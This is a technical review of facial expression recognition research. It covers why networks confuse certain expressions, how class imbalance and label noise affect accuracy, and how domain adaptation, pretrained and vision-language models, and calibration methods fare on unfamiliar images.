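On AffectNet, all seven of Wu's networks had their lowest F1 score on neutral (51% to 56%), and fear was one of their better categories (65% to 68%). On RAF-DB, all seven had their lowest score on fear (69% to 78%).

The class mix explains much of this reversal. In AffectNet's balanced validation set, one face in eight is neutral, and some faces from each of the other seven categories are misclassified as neutral. At the error rates of Mollahosseini's weighted AlexNet, these mistakes would make up 47% of "neutral" outputs on a balanced set. Neutral faces are much more common in RAF-DB, so a similar number of mistakes lowers precision less. Fear is rare there, so misclassifying even a few surprised faces as fear lowers its precision.

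A ranking by F1 partly reflects how common each expression is in the test set. The confusion matrix better shows which expressions a network confuses, because each row depends only on images with one label.

### Shared muscle movements

The Facial Action Coding System numbers each visible facial movement, called an action unit (AU). The table lists the main movements in each pair.

| Pair | In common | What separates them |
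|---|---|---|
| Fear and surprise | Raised inner and outer brows (AU1, AU2), raised upper lids (AU5), dropped jaw (AU26) | Fear adds lowered brows (AU4) and stretched lips (AU20) |
| Disgust and anger | Lowered brows, sometimes a wrinkled nose (AU9) | Disgust raises the upper lip (AU10); anger tightens or presses the lips (AU23, AU24) |
| Fear and sadness | Raised inner brows (AU1), lowered brows (AU4) | Fear widens the eyes (AU5) and stretches the lips (AU20); sadness turns the lip corners down (AU15) |
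| Contempt and happiness | Movement at a lip corner | Happiness pulls up both corners (AU12) and raises the cheeks (AU6); contempt usually tightens one corner (AU14) |
| Sadness and neutral | None | Raised inner brows (AU1), lip corners turned down (AU15) |
| Contempt and neutral | None | One tightened lip corner (AU14) |

The first row follows the lists in Michaud, Roy-Charland and Perron (2025), *Effects of Explicit Knowledge and Attentional-Perceptual Processing*, and *Neural Responses to Rapid Facial Expressions of Fear and Surprise*. The other rows follow the usual descriptions, which vary somewhat between authors. A fearful face can have both raised and lowered brows because different muscles pull on them at once, drawing them together while they stay high.

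Michaud and colleagues directly tested whether these movements cause the confusion between fear and surprise. They used photographs of six people making the four shared movements, either without other movements (surprise) or with one or both of the movements specific to fear. The 59 participants viewed one picture per trial for as long as they liked and decided whether it showed fear or surprise.

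| Picture | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Fear, with lowered brows and stretched lips | 92% |
| Fear, with stretched lips only | 77% |
| Fear, with lowered brows only | 47% |
| Surprise | 81% |

Without the stretched lips, participants did no better than chance. They looked at the brows longer when the brows were the only clue, and also rated them as more important, so the errors don't seem to come from inattention or from not knowing that the brows matter. Michaud and colleagues suggest that people may have trouble seeing that the brows are lowered when other muscles are raising them. Participants still got some information from the brows, answering "fear" for 47% of the pictures with lowered brows but only 19% of the surprise pictures.

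This also fits the results with masks, which hide the lips and leave only the weaker of the two clues.

For *Space-by-time manifold representation of dynamic facial expressions for emotion categorization* (2016), Delis, Chen and colleagues generated animated faces with random combinations of one to six movements from a list of 42, so that they did not have to decide in advance what each emotion looks like. Sixty people each watched 2,400 animations and labelled each one as one of the six basic emotions or "other". The researchers then worked out which movements had led to which answers.

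Raised upper lids led people to answer both "fear" and "surprise" and were almost useless for telling the two apart (53% correct, where guessing gives 50%). A component combining stretched and pressed lips was the best single guide, at 74% correct. A wide-open mouth with raised outer brows pointed to surprise. In both the experiment and Michaud's photographs, therefore, the mouth is the best place to look to tell fear from surprise.

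Delis and colleagues found that people associated a wrinkled nose with anger as well as disgust, although it is usually described as the main sign of disgust. The mouth again separated the two. Stretched lips with a raised cheek suggested disgust, while funnelled lips with one side of the upper lip raised suggested anger. The animations were artificial, and real angry people may seldom funnel their lips, so the results may reflect people's expectations more than real facial movements.

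The two experiments are good evidence that shared movements confuse people, but neither involved a classifier. A network could rely on other details, although this is less likely because its errors are similar to people's. Researchers could test this by running a network on Michaud's four kinds of picture.

### Weak expressions

Neutral faces share no muscle movements with sad or contemptuous ones, so overlapping movements can't explain why neutral is confused with either. The most likely explanation is that the movements of sadness and contempt are too slight to notice or to count as an expression. AffectNet's annotators were told to ignore an expression's strength as long as the face showed the emotion, and each had to decide how much movement was enough.

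Annotators confused some expressions with neutral much more often than others. When one annotator chose sad, the other chose neutral 11.8% of the time. The rates were 10.2% for contempt, 8.1% for anger and 6.3% for happiness, but only 3.1% for fear, 2.0% for surprise and 1.5% for disgust. Annotators may have used the last three labels mainly for strong expressions. A slightly raised brow can mean mild interest, for example, whereas slightly lowered lip corners are enough to make someone look sad, and some people's lip corners turn down at rest.

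The best experimental support comes from the earlier test of the CERT software, in which CERT missed most subtle expressions but few intense ones. The test doesn't show how many of the missed expressions CERT labelled neutral.

### Small images

In their EfficientNetB2 study, Naik, Bagayatkar and Singh blame FER2013's 48×48-pixel images for two of the main confusions. They argue that blurred eyes and mouths make fear look like surprise, and that a small image loses the slight curve of the mouth that separates sad from neutral. The explanation for fear and surprise is plausible. Both can involve a dropped jaw, which covers many pixels and should remain visible in a small image. The lowered brow that helps separate them covers only one or two pixels, so it should be harder to detect.

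However, the EfficientNetB2 study did not compare sharp and blurred versions of the same faces. The same pairs of expressions are also confused in AffectNet, where faces average 425 pixels across, so low resolution isn't necessary for these confusions, though it may make them worse.

GPT-4o and GPT-5 answered "neutral" so often that both had an overall accuracy of about 23%. Zhang and colleagues blame blur for this too, but something other than image quality must have caused most of these answers, possibly the way the OpenAI models handle requests to judge people's emotions. On AffectNet, whose pictures are mostly much larger, GPT-4o scored 12.7%, almost exactly the 12.5% that a program would get by always answering "neutral". Gemini-2.5-Flash scored 48% on the same pictures.

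### Missing movement and context

A photograph doesn't show the order in which parts of the face moved. Delis and colleagues found that the movements in their animations fell into an early burst, which peaked after about 0.4 seconds, and a late one, which peaked after 0.75 seconds. When they predicted people's answers from both bursts, they were right 54% of the time for fear and 77% for surprise, compared with 50% and 73% when they used only the better of the two bursts.

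Those gains are small, but most random movements in that experiment lasted through both bursts, so the timing added little information. In a second experiment, ten new participants judged whether an animation matched an emotion word. Delis and colleagues swapped the early and late movements in half of the animations, which significantly changed participants' accuracy. Even with the original order, the typical errors were again confusing fear with surprise and disgust with anger.

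Video classifiers confuse the same expressions, even though they have access to the order of movements. Wu and colleagues tested five on film clips from DFEW. The classifiers mistook 21% to 31% of fearful clips for surprised ones, about the same rate as the FER+ network on still images. They also labelled 34% to 48% of disgusted clips as neutral, although these percentages apparently represent only 10 to 14 of 29 clips.

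Context may matter more than facial movement for telling surprise from fear. A person who opens a door to a room full of friends could make the same face for the first half second as one who finds a burglar. In *Weaknesses of Facial Emotion Recognition Systems*, Jamróz and colleagues argue that a single picture may not contain enough information to distinguish the two expressions. None of these experiments added or removed context, so its effect on this pair remains an assumption.

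### How rare labels lose

When a face could carry either of two labels, *a* and *b*, the odds depend on both the image and how common the labels are:

P(a | x) / P(b | x) = [P(x | a) / P(x | b)] × (π_a / π_b)

The first ratio on the right is the evidence in the image *x*, and π is each label's share of the training images. A network trained without weighting learns these odds and outputs the more likely label. AffectNet has 16,288 surprised faces and 8,191 fearful ones, so the network outputs "fear" over "surprise" only when the evidence in the image favours fear by more than about 2 to 1.

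To see what this does to recall, suppose a network reduces each face to a single score. The scores for each expression follow a bell curve, and the two curves are two standard deviations apart. With equal numbers of both expressions, the network would recognise 84% of each. AffectNet's counts change that as follows:

| Pair | Images | Evidence needed for the rarer label | Recall, rarer label | Recall, more common label |
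|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear and surprise | 8,191 and 16,288 | 2.0 to 1 | 74% | 91% |
| Disgust and anger | 5,264 and 28,130 | 5.3 to 1 | 56% | 97% |
| Contempt and neutral | 5,135 and 80,276 | 15.6 to 1 | 35% | 99% |

The expressions are equally hard to tell apart in all three rows. Only the number of images differs, and that alone makes the network miss almost two-thirds of the contemptuous faces. The network is still working correctly, since these choices give the highest accuracy on images with the same class mix.

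The lopsided errors on FER+ match this calculation. The unweighted network mistook disgust for anger in 57.9% of cases and anger for disgust in 0.7%. On AffectNet, where the network was weighted, the rates were 10.6% and 11.1%. Weighting made the errors nearly symmetrical, but some remained because angry and disgusted faces still looked alike.

Comparing two datasets is only suggestive, but Mollahosseini and colleagues also compared networks trained with and without weighting on AffectNet alone. On the balanced test set, weighting raised the F1 score from 0.08 to 0.59 for contempt and from 0.54 to 0.66 for fear. Contempt, the rarer expression, gained more, as expected. The unweighted network had also learned more about contempt than its first choices showed, because its F1 score for contempt rose from 0.08 to 0.49 when its second choice was counted as well.

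Rare labels are also at a disadvantage because the network trains on few different examples of them. Mollahosseini and colleagues repeated the rare images until every category was as large as happiness. That should shift the balance about as much as weighting does, but the F1 score for contempt reached only 0.18. They think the network memorised the repeated faces.

Many researchers attribute weak results on disgust, fear or contempt to a lack of training images. Barsoum and colleagues give this explanation for FER+, and *Text-guided Weakly Supervised Framework for Dynamic Facial Expression Recognition* (2025) gives it for two video datasets.

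The labels explain the poor results for fear on FER2013 better than rarity does. Fear is more common than surprise in the dataset, but the EfficientNetB2 network recognised 42% of fearful faces and 82% of surprised ones. It also recognised 70% of disgusted faces, with help from weighting, although disgust is by far the rarest category. The crowd workers who relabelled the images for FER+ called far fewer of them fearful, so many of the faces labelled fearful that a network classifies as something else apparently do not look fearful to most people either.

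### Do the confusions differ between cultures?

The experiments above used a narrow range of people. Delis and colleagues showed White faces only to White Western observers who had had little contact with other cultures. Michaud's six models were also White. These studies explain why that group confuses fear with surprise, but other groups may give more weight to the eyes or the mouth and make different mistakes.

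Kim and Wallraven's relabelling study in Seoul doesn't settle the question, because a trained annotator chose its faces for being confusing. A proper test would need a separate confusion matrix for annotators from each country. It would also need to compare the predictions of networks trained on AffectNet with each group's labels, because the networks may have learned how one team of 12 annotators distinguished fear from surprise.

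## Which methods narrow the gap between benchmark and field?

Large pretrained models have brought the clearest gain on unfamiliar photographs. In one test, a network that reused such a model's features averaged 57% on four datasets it had not trained on, compared with 47% for a plain network. The lead shrank to under four points when both networks were larger. Training on all the annotators' votes has added one to four points. Methods that discount doubtful labels have mostly helped on test images from the same dataset as the training images. A system can also decline to answer on difficult faces, which avoids errors but loses some correct answers.

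### Training on all the votes

Barsoum and colleagues collected ten votes per face for FER+, then trained the same network in four ways. Here p_k is the share of annotators who chose category *k* for an image, and q_k is the probability the network assigns to that category. Training lowers a loss summed over all images. The table shows each method's loss for one image and its effect on a face with six votes for neutral and four for sad.

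| Scheme | Loss for one image | Effect on the 6–4 face |
|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | −log q_m, where *m* is the majority label | Pushes "neutral" towards 100% |
| Multi-label learning | −log of the largest q_k among labels with over 30% of the votes | Accepts either "neutral" or "sad" |
| Label drawing | −log q_d, where *d* is a label drawn at random from the votes on each pass | Trains on "neutral" in about 60% of passes and "sad" in 40% |
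| Whole distribution | −Σ p_k log q_k | Pushes the output towards 60% "neutral" and 40% "sad" |

The last two schemes have the same training objective on average, because −log q_d averaged over many draws equals −Σ p_k log q_k. Label drawing is therefore a noisier version of training on the whole distribution. Consistent with this, both schemes beat majority voting by just over one point over five training runs each, and the difference between them was within the variation from run to run.

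It is a little surprising that majority voting lost, because it trains the network to predict the majority label, the only one the test counted as correct. A likely reason is that it treats a 6–4 vote the same as a 10–0 vote and pushes the network towards certainty on both, even though a new panel might well reverse the 6–4 vote. Multi-label learning did worse than Barsoum and colleagues expected, and they suspect this is because it accepts several answers in training while the test accepts only one.

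That gain was on FER+ itself. Kawamura and colleagues tested a related method, MIDAS, across two video datasets with ten votes per clip. MIDAS blends two clips frame by frame and blends their vote shares *y* in the same random proportion λ:

x̃ = λx_i + (1 − λ)x_j and ỹ = λy_i + (1 − λ)y_j

The table gives accuracy on the dataset that the network had not trained on.

| Network | DFEW to FERV39k-Plus: majority labels | MIDAS | FERV39k-Plus to DFEW: majority labels | MIDAS |
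|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSM | 37.6% | 41.7% | 43.9% | 46.0% |
| VideoMAE | 46.5% | 48.6% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| MAE-DFER | 53.0% | 54.8% | 52.1% | 54.6% |

MIDAS raised accuracy every time but closed only a small part of the gap. MAE-DFER scores 68.7% on FERV39k-Plus when trained on it, so its rise from 53.0% to 54.8% with MIDAS recovers about two of the 16 lost points. For two of the three networks, average recall on FERV39k-Plus fell slightly, so the extra correct answers were mostly on common expressions. Kawamura and colleagues did not test the votes without the blending across datasets, so the votes' share of the gain is unknown. On DFEW itself, the votes alone accounted for 1.8 points of MAE-DFER's 2.1-point gain.

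Training on annotators' votes can teach a network which faces people disagree about. It can't be applied to most of AffectNet, where each face has one annotator, and it doesn't help when a second dataset's annotators place the boundaries between expressions differently.

### Discounting doubtful labels

When each face has only one label, a method must use the network's behaviour to estimate which labels are wrong. The Self-Cure Network (SCN) gives each training image a weight, pushes the weights of clear and doubtful images apart, and replaces some doubtful labels with the network's prediction. Erasing Attention Consistency (EAC) erases random patches of a face and penalises the network if it relies on different features in the picture and its mirror image. This makes it harder for the network to memorise a wrong label from a small detail.

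*Generalizable Facial Expression Recognition* lets readers compare such methods with a plain network. All the networks in the table were trained on RAF-DB. The last column averages their accuracy on FER+, AffectNet, SFEW and MMA, another large collection of faces.

| Method | RAF-DB | Four unseen datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Plain ResNet-18 | 88.4% | 46.7% |
| SCN | 87.3% | 45.7% |
| RUL (relative uncertainty learning) | 88.7% | 46.4% |
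| EAC | 89.5% | 44.7% |
| Latent-OFER (for covered faces) | 89.1% | 44.2% |
| CAFE (the paper's own method) | 88.7% | 57.2% |

None of the three noise-robust methods beat the plain network on unseen data. EAC scored one point higher than the plain network on the dataset it was trained on, but two points lower on the others. The methods might do better with noisier training labels. When trained on AffectNet, SCN averaged 53.8% on the other datasets, ahead of EAC (50.4%) and RUL (43.7%), but the paper includes no plain network trained on AffectNet for comparison.

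One weakness of these methods is that they can treat an unusual label as a wrong one. If the network predicts surprise for a face labelled fear, the annotator may have made a mistake, or people may disagree about the face. Inoshita and Ueno (2026), in *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift*, measured the correlation between several methods' uncertainty scores and disagreement among FER+ annotators. It was 0.44 for SCN, 0.61 for EAC and 0.67 for a network trained on the annotators' votes. They ran SCN and EAC on features from a newer network, so the original versions might score differently.

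Discounting careless training labels can limit the damage they do, but it doesn't correct the test labels or add poorly lit faces to a dataset that has only well-lit ones.

### Attention to the visible parts of the face

Region attention networks, such as the RAN system from 2019, cut a face into overlapping crops, turn each crop into a list of features F_i and combine them with learned weights w_i:

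F = Σ w_i F_i / Σ w_i

RAN weights separate crops of the face. If a hand covers the mouth, that crop should get a low weight, so that the prediction depends mostly on the eyes and brows. On FER+, RAN scored one point higher than a plain network on all faces and about five points higher on heads turned more than 45 degrees. This is a real gain on hard faces, but those faces came from the same dataset as the training images.

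Latent-OFER detects the covered patches and reconstructs them before classifying the face. It scored below the plain network on the four unseen datasets in the table above. Most faces in those datasets are uncovered, so they were not a fair test of what it was designed to do, but handling covered faces evidently did not help the network with other kinds of domain shift.

Attention also can't recover what the camera did not record, and a reconstruction of the face behind a mask is only a plausible guess. Attention doesn't separate expressions that look alike on a fully visible face either. Wang and colleagues' LaCoVL-FER network concentrates on the eyes, brows and mouth, but most of its errors on FER+ and AffectNet involve pairs of expressions that are commonly confused.

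### Adapting to the new images

Domain adaptation uses labelled images from an existing dataset (the source) together with unlabelled images from the new setting (the target). Many versions train the network to minimise

classification loss on the source + λ × difference between source and target features

Only the first term needs labels. Some methods measure the second term by comparing the average features of the benchmark and field images. Adversarial methods instead train another network to tell the two sets of images apart, and penalise the classifier whenever that network succeeds.

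*MotivNet* (Medicharla and Yilmaz, 2025) lists published results for three methods of adapting models from RAF-DB to FER2013. CSRL scored 55.5%, ECAN 56.5% and AGRA 59.0%. The ResNet-50 that Suresh and colleagues trained on RAF-DB scored 54.6% without adaptation, and 70.5% when trained on FER2013. Adaptation therefore seems to recover one to four of the 16 lost points, although the training details differed.

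Medicharla and Yilmaz object that needing images from the target defeats the purpose of a system meant for the real world, and *Generalizable Facial Expression Recognition* raises a similar objection. This objection is stronger in some settings than in others. A fixed camera above a shop counter records thousands of unlabelled faces on its first day, whereas the developer of a phone app cannot collect images from every future user's home. Even the shop would have to adapt the system again after changing its lighting.

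Unlabelled images show what the new faces look like, but not which of them the new annotators would call neutral. Labelled images help more. In *Predicting Human Disagreement for Calibrated Dynamic Facial Expression Recognition*, Wang, Li and Wang (2026) moved a video network from DFEW to FERV39k. It scored 40.2% unchanged, 45.8% after they retrained only a simple final layer, and 51.1% after fuller training on FERV39k.

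### Large pretrained models

The CAFE method in the table above builds on CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match pictures with their captions. It works in three steps:

1. CLIP turns the face into 512 numbers. Its own weights stay frozen throughout.
2. A smaller network looks at the same face and produces 512 values between 0 and 1, called a mask, which multiply CLIP's numbers.
3. A final layer turns the products into one score per expression. During training only, the program also splits the products into seven groups, one per expression, and scores each expression by the largest value in its group. This extra task is meant to reduce overfitting.

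Training can therefore select among CLIP's features but cannot alter them to fit RAF-DB. This restriction matters more than CLIP itself. When the researchers combined CLIP's features with those of a trainable network and trained a final layer on both, accuracy on the unseen datasets averaged 47.5%, barely above the plain network's 46.7%. When they used the mask without the limit of 0 to 1, accuracy averaged 50.3%.

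The ten-point gain also depends on a weak baseline. CAFE raised a plain ResNet-50's average accuracy on the same four datasets from 54.1% to 57.8%. On AffectNet, it added 2.6 points to the smaller network's accuracy and nothing to the larger one's. Models trained on any of the other datasets had low accuracy on AffectNet, which the paper attributes to AffectNet's noisy labels. The class mix may matter too, since AffectNet's validation images are balanced across expressions and RAF-DB contains few fearful or disgusted faces.

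MotivNet starts from Sapiens, a model that Meta pretrained on about 300 million pictures of people by hiding most of each picture and having the model fill in the rest. Medicharla and Yilmaz took a version that Meta had then trained to locate 308 points on the body, 274 of them on the face. They trained this version further on 26,621 AffectNet faces, split equally among seven expressions. MotivNet scored 62.5% on AffectNet and 53.9% on FER2013.

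They call these results competitive with adaptation methods, but the results are weak evidence that pretraining narrows the gap. Suresh and colleagues' ordinary ResNet-50, also trained on AffectNet, scored 57.7% on FER2013. It was trained on about ten times as many labelled faces, so pretraining probably made up for having far fewer labels but did not improve accuracy on unfamiliar photographs.

### General models for images and text

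General vision-language models accept an image and a written question, so researchers can test them on a dataset without training them on it. In tests by Pandey and colleagues, Qwen3-VL matched the majority label on 58.13% of DFEW clips without such training, and Gemma 4 did so on 46.64%. Qwen3-VL scored slightly higher than the best network that Kawamura and colleagues trained on the other video dataset, which reached 54.6%.

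Training on DFEW raised Qwen3-VL's accuracy on that benchmark by 17 points, to 75.40%. DFEW's official split makes this score easier to reach because the same films and actors can appear in both training and test clips. When Wang, Li and Wang put all of each film's clips in either the training set or the test set, the accuracy of S2D, a specialised network, fell from 76.0% to 71.2%. Pandey and colleagues did not test the trained Qwen3-VL on a second dataset, so nobody knows how much of its gain would carry over to other data.

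Zhang and colleagues tested 20 general models on photographs from the benchmarks' own test sets. The table shows the best of them alongside POSTER++, a specialised network.

| Test images | Best general model | POSTER++ trained on another dataset | POSTER++ trained on this dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAF-DB | 78.7% (InternVL3-38B) | 77% | 92% |
| AffectNet | 50.5% (Gemini-2.5-Pro) | 49% | 67% |

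On AffectNet, the general models had to choose among eight categories and POSTER++ among only seven, which favours POSTER++. Picking the best of 20 models for each dataset favours the general models. Overall, the two approaches did about equally well on datasets they had not trained on, and both did far worse than a network trained on the same dataset. Larger models were not reliably better. Over four datasets, Qwen2.5-VL scored 53.8% with 7 billion parameters, 48.7% with 32 billion and 54.7% with 72 billion.

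Zhang and colleagues then trained their own model, UniFER-7B, on about 360,000 labelled faces from public sources. Gemini-2.5-Flash wrote explanations for many of the correct labels, and the model learned to imitate them. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for giving correct labels in the right format. It outperformed many larger models on the same four datasets. The 360,000 faces probably include training images from those datasets, in which case this gain, too, was measured on images from the same datasets the model learned from.

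How researchers question a model and interpret its answers can greatly change the results. GPT-4o scored 23% in Zhang's tests because it kept answering "neutral", but EMHIC Global's *Can AI Read Human Emotions?* reports that it scored 86% on posed photographs from the NimStim collection. Posed faces are easier to read, but that doesn't explain the full 63-point difference. Hallmen and colleagues likewise found that relying on a model's written answers understates how well it agrees with experts.

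There seem to be no published scores for the strongest models of late 2026 on AffectNet, RAF-DB or FER2013. The closest substitute is a test by the industry-analysis site AIMultiple, which included Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. Accuracy ranged from 51% to 67% on 70 images, a sample so small that no difference between any two models was statistically significant. An older OpenAI model had scored 69% on the same images in January 2026. The two newer models recognised at least 90% of happy faces but only 18% and 30% of angry ones. These results show no sign of a large improvement over the models that Zhang and colleagues tested, but a test of 70 images could easily miss a gain of several percentage points.

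### Were the test images in the training data?

Zhang and colleagues used only images from the datasets' test sets, to prevent leakage. This protects against overlap with the datasets' training images, but general models may still have been trained on the test images, because those images came from the web and copies of the datasets have circulated for years.

If a model's training data includes test images, the effect on its score depends on what text or labels came with them. A face without text reveals little about its label. A caption such as "furious man" could reveal more, especially for FER2013, whose labels began as search terms. A copy of the dataset with its labels would reveal the answers. A model that had memorised the labels of 10% of the test images and was right on 45% of the others would score 0.10 + 0.90 × 45% = 50.5%.

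The low scores on AffectNet make wholesale memorisation unlikely, but some memorisation could still have raised them by a few points. The same doubt applies to MotivNet because Meta has not released the pictures it used to pretrain Sapiens, although that training used no expression labels. A cleaner test would use photographs taken after the model's training ended and labelled under the same instructions as the benchmark's existing photographs.

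A model can also score well on images it has never seen by relying on an unreliable cue. *Reading Smiles* (2025) found that several general models' performance on AffectNet faces shifted consistently depending on whether the teeth were visible. A model that uses teeth as a shortcut for happiness could fail on a snarl or a closed-mouth smile.

### Calibration and withholding an answer

A classifier is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. To measure this, researchers sort the answers into groups *b* of similar confidence and compute the expected calibration error:

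ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

If half the answers have 90% confidence and 75% accuracy, and the other half have 60% confidence and 55% accuracy, the error is 0.5 × 15 + 0.5 × 5 = 10 points.

Temperature scaling, the usual correction for miscalibrated probabilities, divides the network's raw scores by a constant *T* before converting them to probabilities. If two categories have scores of 3 and 1, the first gets a probability of 88% without scaling and 73% with *T* = 2. The order of the categories stays the same, so accuracy does not change.

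A model calibrated on clean images may be poorly calibrated in the field. When Inoshita and Ueno blurred, covered and otherwise degraded FER+ images, a single network's accuracy fell from 85.1% to 60.8% at the highest severity, and its calibration error reached 26.9 points. With temperature scaling, the error was still 15.1 points.

Selective prediction uses a model's confidence, or a better estimate of risk, to decide when to answer. The network that Wang, Li and Wang trained was right on 71.8% of all DFEW clips. When it answered only the 80% of clips with the highest confidence, its accuracy rose to 78.5%. A rule that also considered image quality, predicted disagreement and the stability of the prediction over the clip raised this to 80.6%. Compared with answering every clip, this rule reduced errors from about 28 to 16 per 100 clips, but also reduced correct answers from 72 to 64.

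Wang, Li and Wang's system withheld answers most often on disgust and fear, so a buyer who wants to detect fear would get answers less often than for most other expressions.

### When eight networks agree and people do not

Singh and Pakrashi tested whether networks' predictions are uncertain for the same images that people are unsure about. They trained eight networks on FER+ majority labels and compared the networks' predictions on the 3,572 test images with the annotators' votes.

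| | Networks unanimous | Networks divided | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators unanimous | 22.8% | 5.2% | 28.0% |
| Annotators divided | 33.5% | 38.5% | 72.0% |
| Total | 56.3% | 43.7% | 100% |

The networks all gave the same answer on a third of the images (1,195), although people had disagreed about them. A system that treats agreement among networks as a sign of a clear face would handle these images automatically.

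The networks matched the majority label on 1,092 of those 1,195 answers, so most were correct by the benchmark's standard. Annotators counted as divided even if only one dissented, and networks trained only on majority labels are not taught to reproduce a 9–1 split. The finding is much less of a problem for people who want only the majority label than for those who take the networks' agreement as a sign that annotators agreed.

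On FER+, a confidence threshold does sort faces by ambiguity, though it lets many ambiguous ones through. Singh and Pakrashi also conclude that a threshold does little to remove ambiguous faces, which is too strong for this dataset. On a scale from 0 to 1, human disagreement averaged 0.247 over all the images and 0.156 over the 49.1% with an average confidence above 0.95. The remaining images must therefore have averaged about 0.34, more than twice as much as those above the threshold.

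### Predicting disagreement from the votes

Wang, Li and Wang trained their network to predict the vote counts themselves. It outputs a positive number α_k for each expression. The predicted vote shares are α_k / *S*, where *S* is the sum of the α's, and a larger *S* means a firmer prediction. The probability of the counts n_k from *N* annotators is then

P(n | α) = [N! / Π n_k!] × [Γ(S) / Γ(N + S)] × Π [Γ(n_k + α_k) / Γ(α_k)]

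where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial. The loss is −log P.

Suppose ten votes split 1, 2 and 7. Outputs of (1, 2, 7) and (10, 20, 70) predict the same shares, so the whole-distribution loss in FER+ treats them as equal. The new loss is 2.89 for the first and 2.23 for the second, because the second predicts the correct shares more confidently. If the votes had gone another way, the second would have had the higher loss.

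This change left accuracy almost the same (71.8% against 71.6%) but lowered the calibration error from 5.2 to 3.6 points. Four public networks had calibration errors between 9.4 and 15.8 points. A separate part of the network predicted how strongly annotators would disagree on new clips. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.52 with the actual disagreement, or 0.47 when no film appeared in both the training and test clips.

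By comparison, the confidence scores of Singh and Pakrashi's individual networks correlated at 0.41 to 0.55 with disagreement on FER+. In Inoshita and Ueno's tests, vote-based training reached a correlation of 0.67, but five stronger networks trained on majority labels reached 0.66 when combined. A better network may therefore help about as much as training on votes. Wang, Li and Wang could not check their predictions of disagreement on FERV39k because each clip has a single label. FERV39k-Plus has ten votes per clip, which would now make that check possible.

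### Separating ambiguous faces from unfamiliar images

Low confidence can mean that people would disagree about the face or that the network has never seen an image like it. In the first case a system could report both likely expressions. In the second it should discard the answer. Inoshita and Ueno separate the two cases by training five networks on FER+ and comparing their outputs:

- Total uncertainty is the entropy of the five networks' average output. Entropy is −Σ q_k log q_k, which is zero when one category has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out.
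- Ambiguity is the average of the five separate entropies.
- Unfamiliarity is the total minus the ambiguity.

Suppose all five networks output 60% neutral and 40% sad. The total uncertainty is 0.67, and all of it is ambiguity. If three networks are instead certain of neutral and two are certain of sad, the average output and the total uncertainty are the same, but all of the uncertainty is unfamiliarity. A confidence score computed from the average would therefore be the same in both cases.

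The separation works only partly in practice. When Inoshita and Ueno set the system to reject 70% of degraded images, it kept only 18.0% of the ambiguous but undamaged faces, though this was more than the 9.8% kept using a single network's confidence. The single network's confidence was better at detecting covered faces and at avoiding errors.

The hardest test was RAF-DB. The five networks, trained on FER+, scored about 71% on it, almost 15 points below their 85.7% on FER+. The unfamiliarity score was higher for a RAF-DB image than for a FER+ image only 54% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Inoshita and Ueno consider this desirable, because they regard RAF-DB as a mild change and think the score should react only to serious ones. But a user relying on the score would have had hardly any warning of the drop in accuracy.
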